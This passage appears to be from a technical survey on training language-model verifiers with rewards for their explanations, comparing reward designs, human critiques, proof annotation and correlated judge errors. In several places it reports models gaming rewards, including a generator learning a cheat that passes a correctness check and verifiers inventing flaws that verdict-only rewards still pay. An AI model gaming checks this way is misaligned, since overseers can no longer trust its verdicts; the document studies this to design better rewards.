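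*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference criticisms. Its verifier analyzes the same comparison several times, and Qin and colleagues pair an analysis that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict. They train the verifier to pick the first, alongside its ordinary training on choosing the better answer. This method needs only preference labels, but it treats an analysis that reached the right verdict by luck as the better one. Qin and colleagues argue that the verifier only has to judge which of two analyses is more reasonable, so neither has to be sound. That helps when the wrong verdict follows from a visible mistake, but not when both analyses are guesses.

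### Gains in verdict accuracy

These methods aim to improve explanations, but most experiments also test whether verdicts become more accurate. The fairest comparisons are between two copies of the same model trained on the same data, one with feedback on explanations and one without. Each row below averages over different benchmarks, so the averages are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Verdict reward alone | With explanation feedback |
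|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | Qwen 7B | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Ordered reasons (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*) | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Ordered reasons (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| ReflectRM, training only | Qwen3-4B | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| ReflectRM, training only | Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 76.6% |

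The RM-NLHF figures differ from the paper's, which are averages of 0.6158 without the explanation reward and 0.6481 with it. The higher average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks that the lower one includes. Over all seven, the averages are 0.616 and 0.634, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. The verifier trained with the explanation reward still did better on every benchmark.

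The same correction affects a claim about how well the human critiques transfer to other data. Wang and colleagues also trained MetaRM on comparisons without critiques, using only whether each verdict was right. The resulting verifier averaged 0.633, which they take as evidence that HelpSteer3's critiques are sufficient on their own. The difference between this score and the corrected 0.634 is too small to show that either version is better.

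Ordering the reasons produced the largest gains. For the 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a verifier can judge correctly despite differences in style, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench's coding questions improved most, from 76.2% to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on verdicts alone hadn't taught the model to reliably recognize what makes code correct. The same model did not improve on mathematics in either benchmark.

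R-Align changed explanations much more than verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct verdicts with flawed explanations was 46.9% after verdict-only training and 29.2% after training with the explanation check, while verdict accuracy differed by only 0.8 points. Across both model sizes and all three benchmarks, verdict accuracy rose by more than a point only for the larger model on RewardBench 2, from 88.1% to 92.0%.

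ReflectRM's training gains are also modest, and the smaller model benefited more. Qin and colleagues report higher headline results because they add a selection step after training. The verifier generates eight analyses, takes the one it generated with the most confidence as a baseline, and compares the other seven with it. The analyses that win these comparisons then vote on the verdict. This raised the averages to 76.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 77.3% for the 8-billion one, but each verdict requires fifteen outputs.

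Researchers reported all of these gains from tests of their own methods. Li and colleagues provide a partial check by running two of the earlier methods alongside EnGRICH. Their training set had 60,000 comparisons, including 12,000 with human critiques, and they averaged verdict accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict reward alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
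| Ordered reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither earlier method improved clearly on verdict-only training. The ordered-reasons method needs human critiques, so it trained on only the 12,000 comparisons that had them, while the verdict-only verifier trained on all 60,000. It reached about the same accuracy with a fifth of the data, which is arguably a good result. RM-NLHF used all the data, with MetaRM scoring the part without critiques, so its lack of improvement is harder to discount. However, the models, benchmarks and amount of data all differ from those in the original experiment, and researchers usually put more work into tuning their own method than competing ones.

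EnGRICH gains about 3 points over verdict-only training for both models. Part of the gain comes from a feature that has little to do with scoring explanations. When every output in a GRPO group has the wrong verdict, the verifier normally learns nothing. EnGRICH picks one of these outputs at random, shows the verifier which key points it missed or got wrong, and asks for a revision without revealing which answer is better. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the original in the group, and training can reinforce it.

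Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the Gemma model. The averages here are based on their results on the seven benchmarks.

| Version of EnGRICH | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with flawed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No guided revision | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No explanation reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Explanation feedback only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 22.1% |
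| Frozen key-point writer | 66.7% | 23.0% |

The explanation reward matters more than guided revision on both measures. The fourth row also supports RM-NLHF's finding about mixed rewards. When explanations received feedback only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, verdicts were no more accurate than with verdict-only training, but explanations were still better than in the version without an explanation reward.

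### Proofs with errors marked by experts

In mathematics, the human reference can be an expert's list of errors in a proof. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier this way to grade the proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They used about 2,000 expert annotations, which resemble those in the benchmark and also suggest corrections. To choose which proofs experts would annotate, the researchers had a model check each one repeatedly and favored those on which its verdicts differed.

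During training, the verifier's reward was the same four-level score that gpt-oss-120b assigns to explanations in the benchmark. Unlike the key-point score, this reward penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. But it gives partial credit for correctly rejecting a proof for the wrong reason. The objection "4k+2 is not always even" to the odd-number proof would earn 0.5 from this reward and 0 from DeepSeek's.

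The reward still makes a verifier more cautious about rejecting a proof when it can't find the flaw. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that a proof is flawed but would name the wrong error. Rejecting the proof earns 0.3 on average, and accepting it earns 0.4. With a reward for the verdict alone, rejecting would earn 0.6 and accepting 0.4. In practice, the verifier didn't become more lenient, as the previous section described.

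The finished system has a balanced score of 82.1 on 94 held-out proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. Most of the improvement came from changes other than the explanation reward.

| Step, added in order | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation reward instead of verdict reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 | +2.6 |
| More annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 | −2.6 |
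| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 | +12.7 |
| Eight checks of each proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 | +3.0 |

The additional annotations made the verifier too strict because they covered mostly invalid proofs. The researchers corrected this by adding about 1,200 repaired proofs. They gave the experts' suggestions to the models that had written the flawed proofs, asked for corrected versions, and kept those that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other strong models accepted. Detailed human critiques can therefore also help produce correct proofs for training.

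In the last step, which involves no training, the verifier checks each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes all eight checks. This raised the balanced score slightly more than the explanation reward did, although with 94 proofs neither gain is measured precisely. Adding the steps in a different order could also change each step's gain.

### What human critiques cost

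Scoring explanations adds a moderate amount of computing time. In RM-NLHF, one training step for the 7-billion-parameter model takes 196 seconds, 26% more than the 156 seconds for verdict-only training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the time rises 17%, from 655 to 766 seconds. Over the full 1,200 steps, this adds about 13 hours for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one. These figures depend on scoring some explanations while the verifier is still writing others. If scoring starts only after the verifier finishes writing, each step takes 85% longer for the smaller model and 33% longer for the larger one. The calls to GPT-5 mini cost extra.

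Human critiques are harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues describe collecting good ones as difficult and resource-intensive but don't give a price. The reviewers of the problems and proofs for *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* had doctoral-level training in mathematics. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues argue that collecting critiques can take little extra work when annotators already have to explain their preferences, because they only need to organize their reasons into separate points. This doesn't help with existing datasets that contain no reasons.

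A limited number of human critiques may help considerably. Li and colleagues trained EnGRICH with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques while keeping the 60,000 comparisons the same. Verdicts and explanations both improved as the number of critiques rose, and some of the benefit appeared with the smaller sets. Li and colleagues didn't test more than 12,000, so the results don't show where the improvement would level off.

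Human critiques also leave out valid reasons. If a verifier finds a real problem that no reviewer mentioned, its F1 score drops as if it had invented the problem. Occasional omissions add noise to training that may average out over many examples, but systematic omissions are more harmful. For example, if reviewers rarely run the code they are judging, a verifier that reports what happens when the code runs will often score lower than one that comments on readability, and training will favor the latter.

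Lai and colleagues think the risk of rejecting valid reasons is mostly theoretical, because strong models seldom fail their check. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering on RewardBench 2, only 3.4% of its correct verdicts had explanations that didn't fit the reference. If many different explanations were equally good, strong models should disagree with the references more often.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the RewardBench 2 references come from Gemini 3 Pro, not from people. The low figure shows that two strong language models tend to give the same reasons. On HelpSteer3, where the references do draw on human comments, GPT-5's share was 11.7%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports much lower agreement with people, with even the best models recovering only about 40% of the human points. The two measures differ, since R-Align is based on the decisive reasons while the other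 score counts every point, but Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't yet reliably replace human annotators. If they are right, references written by models may teach a verifier to reason like another model rather than a person.

The references also carry over the annotators' errors and preferences. Gemini merges human reviews for R-Align under instructions to accept the reviewers' findings as fact and not overrule them from its own knowledge, except when a reviewer blatantly goes against the user's request. A reviewer's factual mistake can therefore become part of the standard the verifier has to match. Wang and colleagues warn that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not suit people from other regions or cultures.

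People also disagree about reasons within a single project. For the creative-writing test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three annotators reviewed each of 350 examples, and the researchers discarded every example on which they disagreed, leaving 207. This makes the test more consistent, but it removes cases in which people reasonably value different things, and a verifier for creative writing will encounter many of those.

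Model-written assessments can bias expert annotations of proofs. The experts who marked errors for *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* could see such assessments, including predictions of where each proof first goes wrong. They were instructed not to trust these by default, but the assessments may still have drawn their attention to errors that models already find. The annotations could therefore be least complete for the errors that a verifier most needs to learn to find.

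## How to combine the verdict reward and the explanation reward

Once a developer can score a verifier's explanations, the next choice is how that score should enter the reward. Let $v$ be the verdict reward, 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the explanation's score, from 0 to 1. Researchers have tried four designs:

- Multiplication pays $v \cdot q$. Shao and colleagues use it for proofs, and Lai and colleagues use a strict version in which $q$ is always 0 or 1.
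- A bonus for right verdicts pays $v(1 + \lambda q)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use it.
- Separate tasks pay $v$ on some training examples and $q$ on others, so no single output earns both.
- Explanation reward alone pays $q$ and ignores the verdict.

| Design | Right verdict, sound explanation | Right verdict, unsound explanation | Wrong verdict, sound explanation | Wrong verdict, unsound explanation |
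|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for right verdicts | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate tasks: verdict examples | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate tasks: explanation examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation reward alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Multiplication or a bonus

Multiplication and the bonus differ only when a right verdict comes with an unsound explanation. Multiplication treats that output as a failure, while the bonus still pays it 1. The effect on training depends on the rest of the group. In the earlier group of four evaluations of the odd-number proof, one names the repeated k, two invent a flaw, and one wrongly accepts the proof. Their advantages under the two designs are:

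| Output | Multiplication | Bonus, λ = 0.5 | Bonus, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw, right verdict | +1.73 | +1.15 | +1.41 |
| Each invented flaw, right verdict | −0.58 | +0.23 | 0 |
| No flaw found, wrong verdict | −0.58 | −1.61 | −1.41 |

With the smaller bonus, training still makes the invented flaws more likely, but less strongly than the verdict reward alone. An invented flaw earns 1, so it becomes less likely only if the group's mean reward is above 1. When every verdict in a group is right, a single sound explanation raises the mean above 1. The bonus therefore corrects explanations mainly on work that the verifier already judges well.

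The bonus has the advantage of always preserving the difference in reward between right and wrong verdicts. Li and colleagues prove that in their version, a right verdict earns at least 1 more than a wrong one in the same valid format, however bad its explanation. Under multiplication, a right verdict with an invented flaw earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict, which can leave nothing to learn from on hard problems. Suppose a verifier is right half the time on a problem but gives a right verdict with a sound explanation only 5% of the time. In a group of eight outputs, there is a 66% chance that all earn 0 under multiplication. The group has a better than 99% chance of containing both right and wrong verdicts, which the bonus would reward differently.

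Training with the strict version of multiplication increases how often a verifier gives both a right verdict and an explanation that passes the check. Lai and colleagues measured this share on HelpSteer3 comparisons. For Qwen3-14B, it was 44.5% before training, 40.1% after verdict-only training and 54.0% after training with the product. Verdict-only training lowered the share even though verdict accuracy rose slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%.

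*Right in the Right Way* (2026) makes a similar comparison outside verifier training. It trains generators with one reward for correct output and another from a discriminator, a model that compares the output with human demonstrations. Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for fixing bugs. On a coding task called countdown, however, the generator could easily learn a cheat that passed the correctness check but was easy for the discriminator to detect. Addition still rewarded the cheat, while multiplication reduced its reward to zero. This suggests that multiplication matters most when one reward is easy to exploit and the other is hard to exploit. The reward for a verifier's two-way verdict is easy to exploit, but the reward from a model that grades explanations may be easy to exploit too.

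### Explanations that a rule can check

*OmniVerifier-M1*, the image verifier of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the grading model with a rule. When the verifier decides that an image doesn't match its prompt, it draws a box around the error. The training data contain the true box, so a program can score the explanation by measuring how well the boxes overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the boxes overlap}}{\text{area that the boxes cover together}}$$

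The box earns 1 if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. If the true box is a square 100 pixels wide, a box of the same size placed 20 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.67 and earns 1. At 30 pixels too far, its IoU is 0.54 and it earns 0. A box around the whole image earns 1 only if the error fills most of the image.

Zhang and colleagues know where the true boxes are because they created the errors themselves. For some examples, they kept an image and had GPT-5 write a detailed prompt for it, then alter the prompt by adding or removing an object or changing an attribute or spatial relation. GPT-5 also supplied the box for the altered part. For other examples, they kept the prompt and used image-editing software to remove one object from the image, and the box marks where that object was. A verifier might learn to detect these removals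 from traces of the editing rather than from the prompt, and the paper doesn't test for this.

They trained two models for 80 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO: OmniVerifier-7B, an earlier verifier already trained on verdict rewards, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. In these runs, a correct verdict on a mismatched image earned a reward only if the explanation was also correct, as happens when the two rewards are multiplied. Depending on the version, the model had to explain its verdict by drawing a box, marking a single point inside the true box, or writing text. For text explanations, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether the explanation meant the same as a reference. The table shows scores on ViVerBench, a test of verdicts about images.

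| Starting model | Before this training | Boxes | Points | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

Boxes and text explanations have practically equal scores, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that boxes outperform text. But scoring one box takes 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 for a text explanation, and training with boxes uses about 8 gigabytes less memory on each graphics card. Each training step also takes 21% less time, which saves about three hours over the 80 steps.

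Zhang and colleagues also argue that a rule prevents reward hacking at its source. It does prevent one kind of hacking, since persuasive wording can't change an IoU. But the text version reached the same scores, so this experiment provides no evidence that the verifier was exploiting the text judge. A longer run might have revealed a difference, since the repeated criticisms in RM-NLHF appeared only late in training.

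A rule that checks only location also rewards bad reasons. If the prompt asks for a brown dog and the picture shows a black one, a verifier that boxes the dog because it is "too small" earns full reward. Similarly, in the odd-number proof, the objection to the repeated k and the false objection about 4k+2 concern the same line, so a rule that compared only line numbers would reward both.

Rules can check some text explanations too. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a verifier to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The verifier also selects the evidence it relies on, and the evidence reward is highest when it selects all the true evidence and nothing irrelevant. *Veri-R1* combines addition with multiplication: it adds the evidence and label rewards, but reduces the label reward when the selected evidence is poor. To keep rewards from becoming too rare, it still gives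 half of the label reward if the verifier's hit rate on the evidence is above 50%. This softer penalty could also help with the hard problems on which strict multiplication gives no reward.

### Separate tasks for images

Zhang and colleagues then compared their joint reward with training the verdict and the box as separate tasks. Half of their training images match the prompt and half don't. In the separate version, every image appears once with a reward for the verdict alone, and each mismatched image appears again with a reward for the box alone.

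| Test | OmniVerifier-7B: start | Joint | Separate | Qwen3-VL-8B: start | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts (ViVerBench) | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Locating errors, synthetic images | 0.290 | 0.545 | 0.710 | 0.375 | 0.665 | 0.780 |
| Locating errors, real images | 0.265 | 0.495 | 0.670 | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.725 |
| Finding described objects (RefCOCO) | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.866 |

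Separate training improved verdicts by less than one percentage point over the joint reward but improved error location by 11.5 to 17.5 points. Each location test has 200 held-out images, so the smallest of these gains is 23 images. The evidence that separate training improves error location is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves verdicts.

The verdict gains were also uneven. ViVerBench has 16 kinds of task, and separate training beat the joint reward on 11 of them for OmniVerifier-7B and 13 for Qwen3-VL-8B. For OmniVerifier-7B, counting improved most, from 0.640 to 0.710. Maze scores fell from 0.497 to 0.441 for OmniVerifier-7B and from 0.458 to 0.380 for Qwen3-VL-8B, below each model's score before training. On robot tasks, OmniVerifier-7B fell from 0.728 before training to 0.601 with the joint reward and 0.589 with separate tasks. Practice at drawing boxes may help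 mainly when an error has a clear location, which a bad route through a maze may not have.

The duplicated images make the separate version's batches 1.5 times as large, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the designs at equal batch sizes. Separate training scored 0.006 to 0.009 higher on ViVerBench in all four comparisons. Changing the batch size moved each design's score by less than 0.001, which suggests that chance variation may be small, but they report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which are needed to show how much of the gap is chance.

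The study also lacks a verifier trained on verdicts alone for the same 80 steps. OmniVerifier-7B had already been trained on verdicts, but its rise from 0.650 could come partly from more training of any kind. Qwen3-VL-8B had no such earlier training, so its gain includes whatever the verdict reward contributed. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using explanation feedback but can't show how much that feedback improved verdicts.

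A study of generators also supports keeping reward signals separate. *VeriGate* (2026) scores both the steps of a solution and its final answer, and uses a gate to keep the two kinds of feedback apart. The gate worked better than adding the final-answer reward to every step's score in any of several fixed proportions. But *VeriGate* uses both signals to train one skill, solving problems, so it doesn't directly test giving a verifier separate tasks.

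### The argument about noisy gradients

Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for separate tasks. Each output the verifier samples gives a rough estimate of the gradient, the direction in which training should change the model's weights. With the joint reward, a wrong verdict multiplies the explanation's part of that estimate by zero, so a verifier that accepts a mismatched image gets no feedback on where the error was.

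Let $p$ be the chance that the verdict is right. Let $S$ be the squared length of the average explanation gradient in separate training, and let $V$ be its variance, a measure of how much individual estimates differ. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is $S/V$ for separate tasks. For the joint reward, it is

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{pS}{V + (1-p)S}$$

If $p$ is 0.65, $S$ is 1 and $V$ is 4, the ratio of $S$ to $V$ is 0.25 with separate tasks. The joint reward multiplies the average gradient by 0.65, so its squared length falls to 0.4225. The variance is 0.65 × 4 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 1, or about 2.83, and the ratio falls to about 0.15. The joint reward would need about 1.7 times as many mismatched images to get an equally clear signal.

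The proof assumes that a verdict's correctness is independent of the explanation's gradient. This is unlikely, because a verifier that can locate an error will usually also say that the image is wrong. In the extreme case, every output with a good box also has a right verdict. Multiplying by the verdict reward then removes only outputs that would have received no reward anyway, and the two designs have the same ratio. The theorem also leaves out that DAPO, like GRPO, compares rewards within a group. In the actual training, an output with a reward of 0 therefore usually has a negative advantage and still affects the weights.

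The paper emphasizes the case in which $p$ is close to zero and the explanation signal almost disappears. For a two-way verdict, $p$ normally starts near 0.5 even if the verifier guesses, and both models scored about 0.65 on ViVerBench before training. But only mismatched images have boxes, so the relevant accuracy is the accuracy on those images. It could be low if the verifier accepts almost everything, as Yang and colleagues' proof verifiers tended to do early in training. Zhang and colleagues expect the joint reward's disadvantage to be somewhat smaller in larger models, which make better verdicts from the start.

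Their batch-size test suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. If $B$ is the smaller batch size and the mix of examples stays the same, a separate-task batch of size $B$ has $B/3$ box examples, while a joint batch of size $1.5B$ has $0.75B$ mismatched images. The ratio for a batch is proportional to the number of such examples. With the values above, it is $0.083B$ for the separate batch and $0.112B$ for the joint one, so the joint run should have had the clearer signal. Yet separate training at size $B$ still scored higher on ViVerBench (0.6672 vs. 0.6617 for OmniVerifier-7B and 0.6792 vs. 0.6708 for Qwen3-VL-8B) and on RefCOCO for both models.

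### A joint reward can favor acceptance

Another possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss, is that the joint reward is easier to earn by accepting an image. A correct verdict on a matching image earns 1 without an explanation, while a correct verdict on a mismatched image earns 1 only if the box also passes.

Suppose the verifier assigns probability $r$ to an image being mismatched, and probability $b$ to the verifier's box passing if the image is mismatched. Rejecting the image earns $rb$ on average and accepting it earns $1-r$, so the verifier should reject only if $r$ is above $1/(1+b)$. If a correct verdict instead earns 1, and a sound box adds a bonus of $\lambda$ to a correct rejection, rejecting earns $r(1+\lambda b)$ on average and the threshold becomes $1/(2+\lambda b)$.

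| Chance that the box passes | Joint reward | Bonus, λ = 1 | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Reject above 78% | Reject above 44% | Reject above 50% |
| 50% | Reject above 67% | Reject above 40% | Reject above 50% |
| 80% | Reject above 56% | Reject above 36% | Reject above 50% |

OmniVerifier-7B located 29% of errors in synthetic images before training. At that rate, the joint reward encourages it to accept an image even when it estimates a 75% chance that the image is wrong. This incentive weakens as its boxes improve. It is similar to the incentive for silence in DeepSeek's reward, but here it comes from the verifier's uncertainty about where the error is, even when an error is fairly likely by its own estimate. The bonus encourages rejection instead, because only rejections can earn it. Training on separate tasks gives the verifier no incentive to favor either verdict.

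Zhang and colleagues could check this by reporting verdict accuracy separately for matching and mismatched images. If the hypothesis is right, the joint version should accept more mismatched images than the separate version, especially early in training. The bias shouldn't arise in the same way when a verifier chooses between two answers, because it has to explain either choice.

### Paying for explanations when the verdict is wrong

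Separate tasks reward good explanations without requiring a correct verdict. In the RM-NLHF experiments, Wang and colleagues normally gave the explanation bonus only for correct verdicts, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. When they removed this restriction, a change similar to using separate tasks, average accuracy fell from 0.6481 to 0.6282. The two versions began alike, but later in training the explanation reward stopped rising or declined in the version without the restriction.

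The drop is smaller than it looks, because the higher average again leaves out a benchmark. Over all seven benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from 0.634 to 0.628. The unrestricted version did worse on five benchmarks and slightly better on two, and it still beat the verdict-only version, which averaged 0.616. The experiment supports rewarding explanations only when the verdict is right, but it doesn't show that rewarding them despite wrong verdicts does serious harm.

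The earlier tests of mixed rewards also fit poorly with the idea of separate tasks. Rewarding explanations on only part of the data worked worse than verdict-only training in RM-NLHF and about equally well in EnGRICH. Mixing rewards may therefore bring no benefit, and it may sometimes do harm.

Another RM-NLHF test removed the verdict label from the reward on the half of HelpSteer3 without critiques, leaving only MetaRM's prediction. Average accuracy was 55.8% with Qwen 7B, compared with 55.5% for the usual method, and 61.4% with Llama 8B, compared with 63.6%. The whole loss for Llama came from RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. Its average on the other six benchmarks was slightly higher without the label. A learned reward can apparently replace the true verdict in many cases but fail badly on some kinds of material.

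If the reward ignores the verdict altogether, a verifier can contradict its own reasons without losing reward. For example, it could correctly report that response A never names the product and exceeds the character limit, then choose A anyway. Wang and colleagues' verifier in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* came to contradict its reasons in this way, though the paper gives no figures for how often. With separate tasks, other examples still reward correct verdicts, but neither kind of example directly rewards a verdict for agreeing with the reasons written beside it.

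### Why the results may differ

No experiment has tested separate tasks and the bonus on the same material, so explanations for the conflicting results remain hypotheses. The quality of the explanation score may matter more than the design. A box that overlaps the true error locates it correctly, even if the verifier's verdict on the image is wrong. A critique's similarity to a human one is a less certain sign that the critique is sound. In the earlier 49-example test, GPT-5 mini, which scores RM-NLHF's critiques, agreed with human labels 86% of the time. If 5% of critiques with wrong verdicts are sound, and the scorer is right 86% of the time on both sound and flawed critiques, about three quarters of the bonuses for wrong verdicts would go to flawed critiques. Requiring a right verdict would prevent this, and few sound critiques would lose the bonus.

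Another hypothesis is that the problem comes from rewarding the verdict and the explanation in a single output. The whole output shares one advantage, so a bonus for the explanation also reinforces a wrong verdict that follows it. Suppose the bonus $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a group has one right verdict with an unsound explanation, one wrong verdict with a sound explanation, and two wrong verdicts with unsound explanations. If the bonus doesn't depend on the verdict, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The second output has an advantage of +0.30, so training makes its wrong verdict more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' box examples, the reward depends only on the box and the images are all mismatched, so rewarding a good box can't teach the verifier to accept a mismatched image.

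Mixed rewards may fail for a different reason. In RM-NLHF, the verifier performs the same task on both halves of the data and can't distinguish them. A right choice with a flawed critique can therefore receive less reward than sounder outputs on one half and as much as any other right choice on the other, which is contradictory feedback on the same behavior. Judging an image and locating its error are different tasks, so a verifier can learn both without this conflict.

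Training a text verifier with a shared reward and with separate tasks would help to separate these possibilities. Using proofs with errors marked by experts, one version could earn a bonus for naming the marked error, while the other could judge proofs in some examples and locate errors in others. The comparison could be run once with a rule scoring the location and once with a model scoring the written reasons. If separate tasks worked better only with the rule, the quality of the explanation score would be the more likely cause. If they worked better in both cases, the more likely cause would be the shared reward.

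## What better explanations do for labelling, proof writing and revision

Better explanations are worth the effort if they improve the work that depends on the verifier. Shao and colleagues use their verifier to label new proofs, to train a generator and to guide a long search for proofs. Other groups have run more controlled tests, in which two generators learn or revise with different verifiers.

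### Labeling proofs without experts

As a generator improves, the errors in its proofs get harder to find, and experts need more time to label them. Shao and colleagues first sped up this work by showing their experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. When an analysis reports a defect, the meta-verifier checks it $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
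3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed defect, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or drops out of the data.

The paper doesn't give values for $n$, $m$ or $k$. Suppose $n$ is 8, $k$ is 2, and the proof is the flawed odd-number one, which uses one variable for both numbers. If two analyses point out this flaw, the proof gets a 0. If only one does, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. If the only objection is the false one about 4k+2, and the meta-verifier rejects it, the proof gets a 1 even though it is wrong.

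The repeated analyses help because a single one can easily miss a subtle flaw. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw, at least one of eight will find it with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. But false alarms also accumulate. If each analysis of a valid proof has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, eight analyses will produce at least one false alarm for 34% of valid proofs. A meta-verifier that removes four in five false alarms lowers the rate per analysis to 1% and the share of valid proofs with at least one remaining false alarm to about 8%.

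The benefit shrinks if the meta-verifier also rejects real flaws. Under the table's assumptions, one confirmed analysis is enough for a low score in every row except the last.

| Rule for eight analyses | Flawed proofs with a low score | Valid proofs with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| No meta-verification | 94% | 34% |
| Removes 4 in 5 false alarms, keeps all real flaws | 94% | 8% |
| Removes 4 in 5 false alarms and 1 in 5 real flaws | 89% | 8% |
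| Removes 4 in 5 false alarms and half of real flaws | 73% | 8% |
| No meta-verification, but two analyses must object | 74% | 6% |

A meta-verifier that misses half of the real flaws is therefore slightly worse than a rule that requires a second objection. Its errors also persist, because a flawed proof with no confirmed defect gets a label of 1 and enters the training data as correct.

False alarms matter more as the generator improves. If half of its proofs are valid, 26% of the low scores are wrong without meta-verification and 8% with the filter in the second row. If 90% of its proofs are valid, these shares rise to 76% and 42%. A filter that works well early in training may therefore be too weak later.

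The real rate of false alarms depends on the verifier. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used several models to check olympiad proofs and rejected a proof as soon as any check found a flaw. They then reread some of the rejected proofs that the benchmark's human graders had marked as correct.

| Verifier | Real critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
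|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A filter would remove a lot of nonsense from the small Qwen model's output. But most of the apparent false alarms from the stronger models were errors that the human graders had missed, so a filter that rejected those alarms would make the labels worse. The samples are small and the researchers did the sorting themselves, but the results suggest that meta-verification helps labeling most when the verifier is weak.

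### When every check makes the same mistake

The calculation above assumes that the analyses are independent, so that missing a flaw once doesn't change the chance of missing it again. Repeated checks by one model are far from independent. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones in a single check. When eight checks all had to accept a proof, it accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. If the checks had been independent, it would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs and rejected more than 99.9% of invalid ones. The test set has only 94 proofs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

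Extra analyses therefore find fewer new flaws than the calculation suggests. They also add fewer false alarms, so the filter has fewer to remove. The remaining false alarms are mostly ones the verifier repeatedly raises about the same proofs, and the meta-verifier can remove them only if it doesn't share the misunderstanding behind them. The majority vote also works less well when checks share mistakes. If one check wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five independent checks does so 6% of the time, but if all five make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%.

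*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes the limit with a "blind spot", a set of errors about which a family of critics has no information. If a fifth of flaws are in the blind spot and each analysis catches 30% of the rest, eight analyses catch 75% of all flaws and 64 catch 80%. More analyses of the same kind can't raise the total above 80%.

Panels of judges can also share blind spots. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. Some of these shared errors may come from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters rather than from the judges.

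### Labels that come from the system they train

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate, sample size or breakdown by score.

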